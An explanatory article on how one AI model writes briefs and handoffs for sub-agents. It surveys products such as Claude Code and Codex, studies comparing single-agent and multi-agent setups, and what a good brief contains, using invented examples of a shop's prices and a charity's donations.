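# Using one AI model to write instructions and handoffs for other AI systems

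## What it means for one AI model to instruct another

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text in reply. The text that tells it what to do is called a prompt. Most people still write their own prompts, but a model can write them too. A person describes a goal to a general conversational model, which then writes the instructions for a second model. The second model may be a different product, a cheaper model from the same company or a fresh copy of the first. Office workers do this when they polish a prompt in a chat window, and some programming tools do it when they start several helpers for one request. In many of those tools, people see the instructions only if they look for them.

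### Three everyday cases

In the simplest version, a person copies a prompt written by one model and pastes it into another. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer customers' emails describes the job to a chat model, asks for a prompt, reads the result and pastes it into the tool that will answer the emails. Because the person moves the text by hand, they have a chance to correct it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added a prompt-writing feature to its console for software developers in May 2024. According to *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024), the developer describes the task and Claude drafts a reusable prompt, using techniques such as having the model reason in steps. Anthropic advises developers to describe the task and the desired output in detail, which makes sense because the drafting model has little else to work from.

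A model can also write the system prompt of a specialist agent, which is the set of standing instructions placed before the conversation to define the agent's role and rules. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model makes a tool call, which is a request to read a file, search the web or run a command. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

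Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, will write a specialist agent on request. Its documentation page *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a "code-improver". The user asks for an agent that suggests improvements for readability, performance and best practices, explains each issue, shows the old code beside the new, only reads files and runs on the Sonnet model. Claude turns this request into a short file. In the sample file, "only reads" becomes a list of three permitted tools, none of which can change anything. The three criteria for improvement go into a description field, which the main model uses to decide when to call the specialist. The system prompt is two sentences long and doesn't mention them. The request therefore ends up in several places, and the specialist doesn't read all of them. This is only a sample from a manual, though, and a later task message might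 well give the specialist the criteria.

In the third case, models pass instructions to each other while a task is running. *Subagents*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives a real example. Willison gave Claude Code a screenshot of a page on his website that shows the differences between two versions of a text, and asked for a darker red or green on the individual characters that had changed. Before editing anything, Claude Code wrote instructions for a second agent, whose only job was to find the relevant code. The instructions listed four kinds of file to look for, three directories to check and five search words, but did not mention individual characters or darker colours. The second agent reported the file, the line numbers and the function that produced the display, which Willison judged to be everything the first agent needed to start editing. He writes that models "generally have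 good taste in prompting strategies" when they prompt themselves. That is one experienced user's impression, but the example supports it, because Claude Code narrowed his request to a search and left out only details that the second agent did not need to find the code.

A few names will make the rest easier to follow. The model that received Willison's request, split off the search and wrote the instructions is the orchestrator; companies also call it the root, lead or parent agent. The model that did the searching is a sub-agent. The instruction between them is a brief, whether it takes the form of a system prompt, like the code-improver's, or of a single task message, like the one Willison's search agent received. Handoff is the wider word, for any written material that one agent passes to the next, so the report that came back was a handoff as well. (Some software kits keep "handoff" for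 passing control of a whole conversation from one agent to another.)

### What a sub-agent knows

A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which engineers measure in tokens, or fragments of words. Willison puts the usual limit at around 1,000,000 tokens and adds that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. A long programming session fills the window with file contents, test logs and abandoned ideas. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, a session can become less reliable as this material buries the useful information. Sub-agents help avoid this problem by keeping the clutter in their own windows and returning only a summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) defines a sub-agent as an isolated instance of Claude that takes a task, does the work and returns only the result.

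The isolation has a cost, and much of what can go wrong in delegation comes back to it: a sub-agent normally knows only what it receives at the start. In Claude Code it begins with a fresh context window. It sees neither the conversation with the person nor the files that the orchestrator has already read. Claude writes a message that summarises the task, and the sub-agent works from that. A few other things load beside the message, which Anthropic lists:

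- the sub-agent's own system prompt, with some details about the computer it is running on;
- the project's standing instruction files and saved notes;
- a snapshot of the state of the code;
- any packaged instructions ("skills") named in the sub-agent's settings;
- in some set-ups, the names of other agents it can write to.

None of these files is a record of what the person said ten minutes earlier. The sub-agent gets the brief instead of the conversation, so if the person mentioned a preference or a worry and the orchestrator did not write it down, the sub-agent can't know about it unless it happens to be in one of those files.

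A human assistant given thin instructions can fall back on what they overheard, or ask. A Claude Code sub-agent lacks the tool for asking the user questions, even if its settings file lists that tool. Two of the built-in sub-agents, including the Explore agent that searched Willison's code, also do not load the project's standing instructions. If a rule must reach them, such as ignoring a certain folder, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking Claude to delegate. If the user names a sub-agent in a request, Claude decides whether to delegate to it. Putting an @ sign before the name guarantees that the sub-agent runs, but Claude still writes the brief. The brief is even harder to read afterwards with OpenAI's equivalent for software developers, because the sample records OpenAI publishes show messages between agents only in encrypted form.

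Since version 2.1.172 of Claude Code, a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, down to five levels below the main conversation. An agent on the third level therefore works from a brief written by a second-level agent that had never seen the conversation either.

How much a sub-agent inherits is a design decision, however, and products differ. Claude Code offers a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with the entire conversation so far. OpenAI lets the orchestrator choose how much of the conversation to pass on by setting a parameter called `fork_turns`. In Codex, omitting the parameter seems to pass on everything. Vaughan (2026), in *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2*, reports this as the default, and so do users in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One of them compared two machines with the same set-up. The machine where 360 sub-agents had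 started from a long-running session used 2.6 times as much of its allowance as the one where 352 had started from a new session. Another user had Codex inspect its own source code and concluded that the copy drops some material, such as traces of reasoning and tool calls, but keeps the rest of the history.

These findings come from users, not OpenAI, and a default can change with the next release. If they are right, many Codex sub-agents in 2026 did see the conversation, and "normally" describes the design of Claude Code better than that of Codex. Copying the full conversation makes omission, where the brief leaves out information the sub-agent needs, less likely. But it costs more and increases leakage, where information reaches a sub-agent that does not need it or should not have it.

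It can also make sense to leave the history out on purpose. According to course slides from UT Austin, an agent's history contains every compromise it made while building something. On this view, a second agent is valuable when its separation from the first changes its judgment, so the lecturer's rule is that the sub-agent "gets evidence, not history". That seems right for a reviewer, but an agent that has to build what the person wanted may need the history because the person may have explained it there.

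### From model-written prompts to a product feature

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, November 2022) presented evidence that a model could write instructions about as well as a person. The researchers had one model generate and select instructions, then measured how well another model performed when following them. On all 24 tasks of one test set, these instructions matched or beat human-written ones.

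In open-source frameworks released in 2023, several models worked together in assigned roles. AutoGen let developers set up conversations between agents. MetaGPT and ChatDev gave copies of a model the roles of staff at a small software company, including managers, programmers and testers. People had written the roles in advance, but the models wrote the plans, specifications and criticisms they sent each other.

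On 6 November 2023, OpenAI gave the general public a version of the specialist agent. *Introducing GPTs* (2023) announced custom versions of ChatGPT that combined instructions with extra knowledge and that anyone could build without programming. GeekWire reported from the launch that people could create them through ordinary conversation.

Sub-agents became a standard part of coding tools in 2025 and 2026. Catherine Wu, the product manager of Claude Code, said in a remark Willison recorded on 15 October 2025 that a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, now powered the Explore sub-agent, while a larger one remained the default for the main work. OpenAI released sub-agents in Codex to all users on 16 March 2026, after several weeks of preview. Willison (2026) observed in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that coding agents widely supported the pattern by then. Outside programming, Anthropic had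 built its research system the same way. OpenAI has since added a beta feature, available with models up to GPT-6.2, that lets any developer change one setting to have a model divide the work, brief the sub-agents and collect their results.

Products differ in whether the user has to ask for delegation. Claude Code delegates by itself when a task matches a sub-agent's description. Codex delegated only when explicitly asked, according to its documentation from about May 2026. OpenAI's newer feature lets developers choose either policy by adding a sentence or two of instructions.

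The subject reached the business press in October 2026 with Exame's *Agentes de IA podem criar outros agentes* (2026), an explainer for Brazilian readers. It says the user's role is to set objectives, supply context and judge the combined result, and it lists vague instructions and spreading errors among the risks. Eleven days later Anthropic, one of the companies that had promoted sub-agents, partly retreated from them. Its *Building agents* advises many businesses to fold some of their sub-agents back into a single agent, in part because details so often get lost when agents pass information to each other.

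### Where intent can go missing

People who build these systems know that complaint well. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares the effect to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades with each person who passes it on. It draws on the work of Anthropic and its customers, and gives no figure for how much of a message is lost.

When one model instructs another, it can lose the person's intent, which is what they want achieved and why, including limits they may not have stated. Suppose a shop owner tells an orchestrator to put the new prices on her website, keep the old ones for members, and publish nothing until her accountant has confirmed the tax rate. She doesn't mention that trade customers have a separate price list, and no model asks. The orchestrator may leave the members' rule out of the brief, and the sub-agent that edits the pages will then apply the new prices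 to everyone. It may alter the rule, so that "keep the old prices for members" becomes "give members a discount". It may also weaken the condition about the accountant, which is a blocker, an unmet requirement that forbids an action until someone with authority resolves it. A brief that says to "check the tax rate where possible" turns that blocker into advice. Finally, the sub-agent may report that the correct prices are ready, and the orchestrator may tell the owner so without opening the page.

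The handoff from a sub-agent back to the orchestrator can fail for mundane reasons. Before version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, when a usage limit or server fault cut a sub-agent off, the orchestrator could receive the text of the error message as if it were the sub-agent's findings.

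## How work is divided among agents, and when delegation pays

Details of a person's request can get lost at each handoff, so a developer needs a reason to split a task. The shop owner with the new prices might do best with one agent that reads her whole message and edits the pages itself. Whether delegation helps with larger jobs is harder to predict and depends a lot on how the system divides them.

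### Four common arrangements

Four arrangements recur, often in combination. They differ in who writes the instructions, how much the recipient sees and what comes back.

| Arrangement | Who writes the instructions | What the recipient sees | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with parallel sub-agents | The orchestrator, during the task | Its brief, plus whatever the product loads beside it | A report to the orchestrator |
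| Fixed pipeline | A developer, in advance, for each stage | The stage's instructions and the previous stage's file | A file for the next stage |
| Transfer of the conversation | A developer, in the specialist's system prompt | Usually the conversation so far | Usually nothing, because the specialist answers the person directly |
| Producer and critic | A developer or the producing agent | The finished work, with or without the requirements | A verdict or a list of faults |

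An orchestrator writes new briefs for each request, so nobody can test them in advance. In a pipeline, a developer writes the instructions for each stage and can test them, but each stage also depends on the file it receives, which a model wrote. If a planning stage leaves the members' prices out of its plan, the stage that edits the pages has no reason to look for them. In an experiment Anthropic describes, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

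Transferring the conversation suits customer service, where a general agent can recognise a billing question and pass the customer to a billing agent. Because the conversation is copied, the billing agent is less likely to miss information it needs but more likely to receive information it shouldn't have. The transfer also depends on the general agent choosing the right specialist. According to Anthropic, specialists work best when their fields are clearly separate and the choice between them is unambiguous.

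A critic needs less explanation than other recipients because it can inspect the finished work. In sample code from Anthropic, the critic receives the requirements and a list of changed files, runs the tests, and returns a pass or fail with any problems. The program adds those problems to the requirements and runs the producer again, for up to three attempts in all.

### Anthropic's research system

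Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in detail how an orchestrator works. The system is Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and the user's connected documents.

The orchestrator first plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system truncates the window beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes briefs for several sub-agents, typically three to five, which search at the same time. Each sub-agent assesses its results as they arrive, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The orchestrator combines the findings and, if it needs more, can start further sub-agents or change its strategy. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to match claims to sources, which makes the last step a small fixed pipeline.

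Anthropic tested a version with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, as the sub-agents. It did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of companies in the S&P 500's information technology sector. The system found the answer by splitting the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

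The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't publish the two scores or the number of questions. If the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%, so the questions must have been hard for it. Anthropic chose the example to illustrate "breadth-first" research, in which many separate searches can run in parallel, and where it says the system does especially well.

Anthropic's systems with several agents also use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent already uses about four times as many as a chat, so the fairer comparison, between several agents and one, is a bit under four to one. The company's later guide for businesses gives a ratio of between three and ten to one for equivalent tasks.

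Anthropic thinks the system works mainly because it uses so many tokens. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The 90.2% advantage over a single agent is therefore difficult to interpret, because a single agent using a similar number of tokens might have closed part of the gap. Earlier work by Ao and colleagues raised this problem: when two systems differ in both structure and the information they can reach, the result can't be credited to the structure. To address it, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five arrangements of one model the same tools and information on 100 prediction-market questions. No two arrangements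 differed significantly after correction for the number of tests, although a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference.

Delegation also went wrong inside Anthropic's system. At first the company let the orchestrator write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic then added rules to the orchestrator's prompt, so people were still writing the instructions that told it how to brief sub-agents. Each brief must now define the boundaries of its task, among other things. A simple fact gets one agent with three to ten tool calls, a comparison gets two to four sub-agents, and complex research may get more than ten.

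A bad brief was harmful partly because it couldn't be corrected while the sub-agents were working. In the 2025 version, the orchestrator waited for a whole set of sub-agents to finish before it continued, and the sub-agents could not consult each other. Anthropic suggests letting sub-agents save long results, such as code or reports, as files and pass back only a reference, so that the orchestrator doesn't have to reproduce them.

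Anthropic considered this design a poor fit for tasks in which every agent needs the same context and for tasks with many dependencies between agents. It thought most programming tasks had fewer parts that could truly run in parallel than research tasks did.

### The case for one agent

The day before Anthropic's post came out, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one sub-agent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding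 of the task.

Yan argues that copying the original request into both briefs is not enough, because in real use the request is usually a long conversation, and the orchestrator has often looked things up before splitting the task. Any of those details may affect what a subtask means, so his first principle is to share the full record of what an agent has done, not just individual messages.

Even giving both sub-agents the same history would not fix the game, because they still can't see each other's work in progress. One may choose a cartoon style and the other a realistic one. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. He concludes that developers should by default use a single agent that works through the task in order. When the history outgrows the context window, a second model can compress it into key details,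 events and decisions, though he warns that this is hard to get right.

Yan offers no measurements and admits that the example may seem contrived. But the example shows a problem that better briefs can't entirely solve, because an orchestrator can't specify every choice before work starts. He also points to Claude Code, whose sub-agents in June 2025 did not work in parallel with the main agent and mostly answered questions without writing code.

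The two posts agree on more than their titles suggest. Yan later said their timing was a coincidence, although Anthropic's can look like a rebuttal, and that both had found reading to be the first use for several agents. Two sub-agents that run the same search waste money, while two that edit the same program on different assumptions may break it.

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, April 2026) offers some experimental support for keeping a whole procedure in one prompt. It tested three customer-service flowcharts, for travel booking (14 steps), Zoom technical support (14 steps) and insurance claims (55 steps). In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the whole flowchart in its system prompt and worked through it on its own. In the other, a program built with the LangGraph framework gave the same model only the instructions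 for the current step, and made an extra call to the model at each fork to choose the branch. Claude Sonnet also played the customers and judged the conversations, 200 for each condition and procedure. A conversation counted as a failure if it scored three or less out of five for task success.

With the single prompt, the model failed on 11.5% of the travel conversations, 0.5% of the Zoom conversations and 5% of the insurance conversations, compared with 24%, 9% and 17% under the step-by-step program. Because a model may be biased when judging text from its own family, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. The single prompt kept its lead on task success, accuracy and consistency, but its lead on sounding natural largely disappeared. The single prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because every call included the whole procedure.

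The researchers trace many of the failures to wrong choices at branching points. If the program misclassifies an insurance claim at the start, the customer gets the wrong questions and then the wrong decision on coverage. One of their published examples is weaker than they suggest. They say the step-by-step agent lost the fact that a €2,600 budget was per person, but in the excerpt they print, the simulated customer had not said so and had called it the total for four people.

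Dennis and colleagues call the LangGraph program an orchestrator, but developers fixed all its instructions in advance, so the experiment can't show how well a model writes briefs or delegates. It does show what can happen when an agent sees only its own step and not the overall plan, which is close to Yan's first principle. The work didn't have to be split, since the longest procedure took up about 2% of the context window. The researchers leave open whether orchestration helps with outside tools, open-ended research or weaker models.

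Ten months after his original post, Yan (2026) narrowed his objection in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition had found that several agents could work on one task if only one of them made changes while the others searched, reviewed or advised. In one version, a cheaper model does the work and calls a stronger one when it gets stuck. Cognition found it best to send the stronger model the full conversation with a broad question such as "what should I do?". Its own smaller model, SWE-1.5, was not good enough at choosing when to call the stronger model, which the company hopes to fix through training. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, because each could take the subtasks it was best at.

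Devin can now also act as a manager that splits a large project among other Devins. This stretches the one-writer rule, since each of them presumably edits code. Yan reports that this took more work than the company expected. Managers wrote overly detailed briefs about code they did not know well and assumed the other agents had the same information they did. Agents also did not pass on discoveries that mattered to the others. Yan still considers looser networks of agents negotiating with each other "mostly a distraction".

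### Parts that can be separated

The two companies base their arguments largely on their own products. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team under more equal conditions: independent agents whose answers a program joined together, an orchestrator with sub-agents, a group that debated as equals, and an orchestrator whose sub-agents could also talk to each other. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total limit on steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The study tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks.

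| Task | Benchmark | Change in score against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Finance Agent | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | BrowseComp-Plus | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | Workbench | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing faults in software | SWE-bench Verified | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench | −19% with an orchestrator, +2% with independent agents |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | PlanCraft | −70% to −39% |

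Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through its sources one at a time and covered too few of them, whereas a team could look into several at once.

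In web research, an orchestrator improved the average score by only 0.2%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 90.2% improvement, because the benchmark and models were different. But most of the advantage seems to disappear when a team gets no more steps than a single agent, which suggests that a good deal of Anthropic's improvement came from the larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent already scored above about 45%. A single agent averaged 57% in Minecraft and only 35% in financial analysis, so the Minecraft losses may reflect a high starting score as well as the step-by-step nature of the task. Six benchmarks provide limited evidence for separating these two explanations, and each combination ran on only 20 tasks in the two programming benchmarks. If the threshold holds for newer models, fewer tasks should benefit from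 a team as single agents improve.

The same paper found that independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator could check the results. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The researchers' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that were not used to build it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting their scores.

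Anthropic recommends dividing a task by the information each part needs rather than by the type of work. An agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it built the feature that way. One agent can research Asian markets while another researches European markets. Separate agents can also build the visible part of a website and the server behind it, provided the developers have agreed exactly how the two will exchange data. By this rule, the shop owner's price list and her exception for members belong in the same brief.

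### Material too long for one context

Even parts of a task that depend on each other may need several agents if one agent can't hold all the material. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, July 2026) studied this trade-off without running any sub-agents. The benchmark gives a model a set of subtasks and a map of which ones need results from which others. The model assigns the subtasks to agents and states what information should pass between them and how far to compress it. A simulator then calculates the quality of the result, the time taken and the tokens used.

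The benefit of using several agents depended heavily on the size of the context window. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, average quality on a scale up to 1 was 0.73 for a team and 0.42 for a single agent, which had to keep compressing its own notes. With 128,000 tokens, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85, so the team added almost nothing. These limits suit the simulated tasks and do not transfer directly to real ones, but a team should still help when the working material exceeds one context window. Raising the maximum number of agents from 16 to 64 barely changed the overall scores.

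The transfers planned between agents mattered more than the number of agents. In workflows of 100 subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini both used about 63 agents. Gemini's plans left out an average of 0.07 necessary transfers and reached a quality of 0.69, while Doubao's left out 22.7 and reached 0.44. At 1,000 subtasks, even Claude Opus 4.8 planned only 44% of the necessary transfers, while Gemini still planned all of them.

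This finding is partly built into the simulator, which halves the contribution of any result that a plan fails to pass on. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty, the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao fell from 0.247 to 0.011. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.82 with real runs in Claude Code, but across only six models, and it dropped to 0.42 without Doubao. A small experiment with real agents is more convincing. On 20 tasks, they let the simulator add at most one missing handoff to each plan and changed nothing else. The average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

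A sub-agent can also help well before the context window is full. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that needs to look up a customer's order while diagnosing a fault. The full order history would add more than 2,000 tokens to the conversation, but a sub-agent can read it and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This works because the relevant details are known in advance. Sub-agents may become less necessary, since a single agent can now compress its own history or load tool descriptions only when it needs them.

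### Results that are cheap to check

Delegation saves little if the orchestrator has to redo the work to check it. Yan makes this point about famous demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler. These projects had a simple test of success that most software lacks.

A separate critic can reduce the effort of checking. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code, which agrees with UT Austin's rule that a reviewer should get evidence and not history. Yan gives two main reasons: the reviewer has to work backwards from the code, so it may question something the user wrongly asked for, and it starts without the clutter of a long session. Cognition does not publish the comparison behind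 its claim about sharing no context, or say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms.

A reviewer that has never seen the request can't tell whether the code does what the person wanted. At Cognition, the coding agent therefore uses the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. The critic in Anthropic's sample code gets the requirements from the start, but it has a different weakness. It runs one or two tests and declares success when they pass, which Anthropic calls the most significant failure of such agents. Anthropic advises instructing the critic to run all the tests and to try inputs that should fail.

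A second agent could easily compare every price on the shop owner's website with her new list. It would still approve a page that shows trade customers the wrong price, because neither her request nor the list mentions trade customers.

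## Writing the brief: what each sub-agent is told

After splitting a task, an orchestrator has to write a brief for each sub-agent. An ordinary sub-agent hasn't seen the conversation, so Anthropic advises developers to put any file paths, error messages or decisions it needs directly into the brief.

Several published lists set out what else a brief should contain. Anthropic's account of its research system lists an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The UT Austin course teaches the same four fields and adds a budget and a stopping rule. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also includes success criteria and the point at which the sub-agent should report that it is unsure. The longest list, in the third-party notes *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts* on Anthropic's published orchestrator prompt, includes background, key questions,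 places to start and standards for judging sources. The advice seems to come from practice, not from experiments that remove one field at a time and measure the effect.

### The fields of a brief

The objective should name one question or result. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns against ever delegating "fix everything", which would leave the sub-agent to choose its own task. UT Austin's much narrower sample brief asks for the cause of an out-of-date schedule PDF. None of the lists has a separate field for the purpose of the work, although "background" could cover it. A sub-agent needs the purpose when a question has several true answers. For example, if the person is wondering whether to replace the whole system that builds the PDFs, one small fix answers the question as written but doesn't help them decide.

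Including known facts in a brief keeps a sub-agent from repeating work or pursuing something the orchestrator has already ruled out. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into proofs a computer can check. Its orchestrator can attach background notes to a brief, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with a counterexample for each. Without that list, a sub-agent could spend its whole run trying to prove a false statement. The notes can also include a memo from an earlier agent that searched a library of existing proofs, so the next agent doesn't have to repeat the search.

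Limits are the things a sub-agent must not do, including any the person set. A sub-agent that doesn't know about a limit can break it while otherwise doing the task well. Whatever the brief says, developers can enforce some limits by choosing which tools a sub-agent gets, as with the read-only code-improver. It is harder to restrict how a sub-agent uses information it has to read for its job.

Guidance on tools and sources stops a sub-agent from looking in the wrong place. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in Slack messages. People testing Anthropic's early research agents also noticed that the agents tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

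When several sub-agents work at once, each brief should specify where that agent's work ends and the others' begins. Otherwise they may duplicate each other's searches, as in Anthropic's semiconductor example, or leave a gap that each assumes another will fill. The orchestrator in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* gives parallel sub-agents separate sets of files to edit, though the software doesn't enforce this convention.

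The output format affects whether the orchestrator can check the result. UT Austin's sample asks for the cause, the file and line that show it, and one minimal fix. The orchestrator can check the cause against that line, whereas a request for "findings" might return several pages of plausible text with nothing to check. The orchestrator may still summarise the report in its own answer. Anthropic advises developers who want the user to see the report verbatim to say so in the orchestrator's instructions.

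A brief also needs a rule for when to stop or ask. Anthropic's early agents kept working after they had enough results, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. In UT Austin's sample brief, the sub-agent must stop after 12 minutes, or sooner if it finds one cause that evidence could disprove. The rule should also cover failures. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that never reported a blocked web page, so the orchestrator kept repeating the request. A Claude Code sub-agent can't question the user directly, but it can end its run with a question. The orchestrator can then resume most sub-agents with their history intact, but not the built-in Explore and Plan agents.

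The brief for a simple search can omit some of these fields. Willison's brief for his search agent had no output format, and its only guidance on effort was to search thoroughly. The search still worked, and a poor answer would have required little more than a second search. Extra detail can also do harm, as Cognition found when its manager agents briefed other agents on unfamiliar code.

### An invented example: the charity's spring mailing

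Suppose the director of a charity writes to an orchestrator: "Donations are down on last year. Find out why, because I have to decide this month whether to cancel the spring mailing. Don't use donors' names." The director, the charity and the figures below are all invented. The orchestrator looks through the charity's files and writes this brief for an analyst agent:

> Use the donations file to explain why donations fell compared with last year. Break the results down by month, campaign and type of donor, and identify the donors who account for most of the decline. Return a summary with key findings and recommendations.

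The brief gives an objective, a source and an output format, but it leaves out the decision about the mailing and the rule about names. The analyst might accurately report that half the fall in donations came from 14 people who stopped giving, and list them. The director would still not know what the mailing brings in or costs, and she would have a list of names she had forbidden. The orchestrator made that list more likely by asking the analyst to "identify the donors".

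A repaired brief might look like this:

> Find out how much of the fall in donations came from people who receive the spring mailing. The director will use the answer to decide whether to cancel the mailing. Donations fell from £410,000 to £352,000. The charity changed its payment provider in November, and some monthly payments failed afterwards. Another agent is investigating those failures, so count the affected donors separately but do not look into the cause. Use the copy of the donations file that has no names column, and the invoices for the mailing. Do not change any files. The director's instruction was "Don't use donors' names." Refer to donors only by number, and do not try to work out who they are. Answer in one sentence first. Then give each year's income from people who received the mailing and from people who did not, with the cost of the mailing. Show how you calculated each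 figure, and explain what the comparison cannot prove. Stop once you have these figures. If the file does not record who received the mailing, report that and do not guess.

The purpose has changed the analysis. The analyst now compares two groups of donors and sets their giving against the cost of the mailing, which was not in the first brief. Some recipients would have given anyway, so the comparison can't prove that the mailing persuaded anyone, and the analyst is asked to explain that limit. The rule about names appears in the director's own words, and the analyst works from a file that has donor numbers instead of names, so it can still follow the same person from one year to the next.

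The orchestrator could have avoided both losses here by pasting the director's three sentences into the first brief, which is a sensible precaution when the request is short. After a long conversation, or when the agents should know different things, the orchestrator has to choose what to pass on to each.

### PerspectiveGap: a test of who needs to know what

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models make that choice, and a later revision covers 33 commercial models from ten companies. Each of the benchmark's 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six agents and gives the model 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. Under a "need-only" rule, the model must give each agent exactly the pieces it needs for its stated job.

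One piece in each scenario is a decoy, a tip about writing prompts such as using consistent tag names. It may help the model writing the prompts but is useless to the agents that will receive them.

The scenarios cover fields such as clinical trials, tax law and journalism. They follow ten patterns of teamwork, each with at least one loop in which one agent produces work and another reviews it. In one scenario, five agents solve optimisation problems. A theorist writes an analysis in one file, a coder writes a program and its results in another, and each has a reviewer. A dispatcher alternates between the two pairs. According to the answer key, the theorist, the coder and their reviewers all need the problem description and the instruction to report back after each turn. The dispatcher needs neither, because it only runs the schedule and receives the reports. The rule for scoring work goes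 to the two reviewers, not to the theorist or the coder.

Every scenario comes in two formats. In the first, the model lists the information each agent should get. In the second, it writes the prompts. Because the information is the same in both, a model that passes the first and fails the second may know what each agent needs but fail to act on it.

Sun and colleagues scored the written prompts with a text-matching program, so that the scores would be reproducible and wouldn't depend on another model's judgment. For each piece of information, the program picks out the words and two- and three-word phrases that distinguish it from the others in the scenario. A required piece counts as included if the prompt contains enough of these, with a threshold of 0.7. A piece the agent shouldn't have counts as leaked at 0.3 or above. A half-copied piece is therefore an omission if the agent needed it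 and a leak if the agent shouldn't have it. The program agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 cases.

Suppose the charity's orchestrator has eight required items to place across two briefs, counting an item twice if both agents need it. The orchestrator places seven correctly but omits the decision about the mailing from the analyst's brief. It also gives the analyst a list of names that only the other agent needs, and copies a prompt-writing tip into one brief. It scores seven inclusions, one omission and two leaks.

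| Measure | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of required items that the model included | 7 ÷ (7 + 1) | 87.5% |
| Precision | Share of included items that belonged there | 7 ÷ (7 + 2) | 77.8% |
| Net match score | Correct items minus leaks and omissions, divided by required items, with a minimum of 0 | (7 − 2 − 1) ÷ 8 | 0.5 |
| Strict pass | 1 if there are no leaks or omissions, otherwise 0 | One omission and two leaks | 0 |

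The researchers average each model's strict pass and net match scores over its answers, and calculate coverage and precision from the pooled totals. The main result is the strict pass rate, which treats a leaked list of names and a leaked formatting tip as equally bad.

### How the models did

On average, the models passed 17.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did far better than the rest, at 62.0%. Each model attempted every scenario in both formats and in two shuffled orders.

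| Model | Listing the pieces | Writing the prompts | Combined pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
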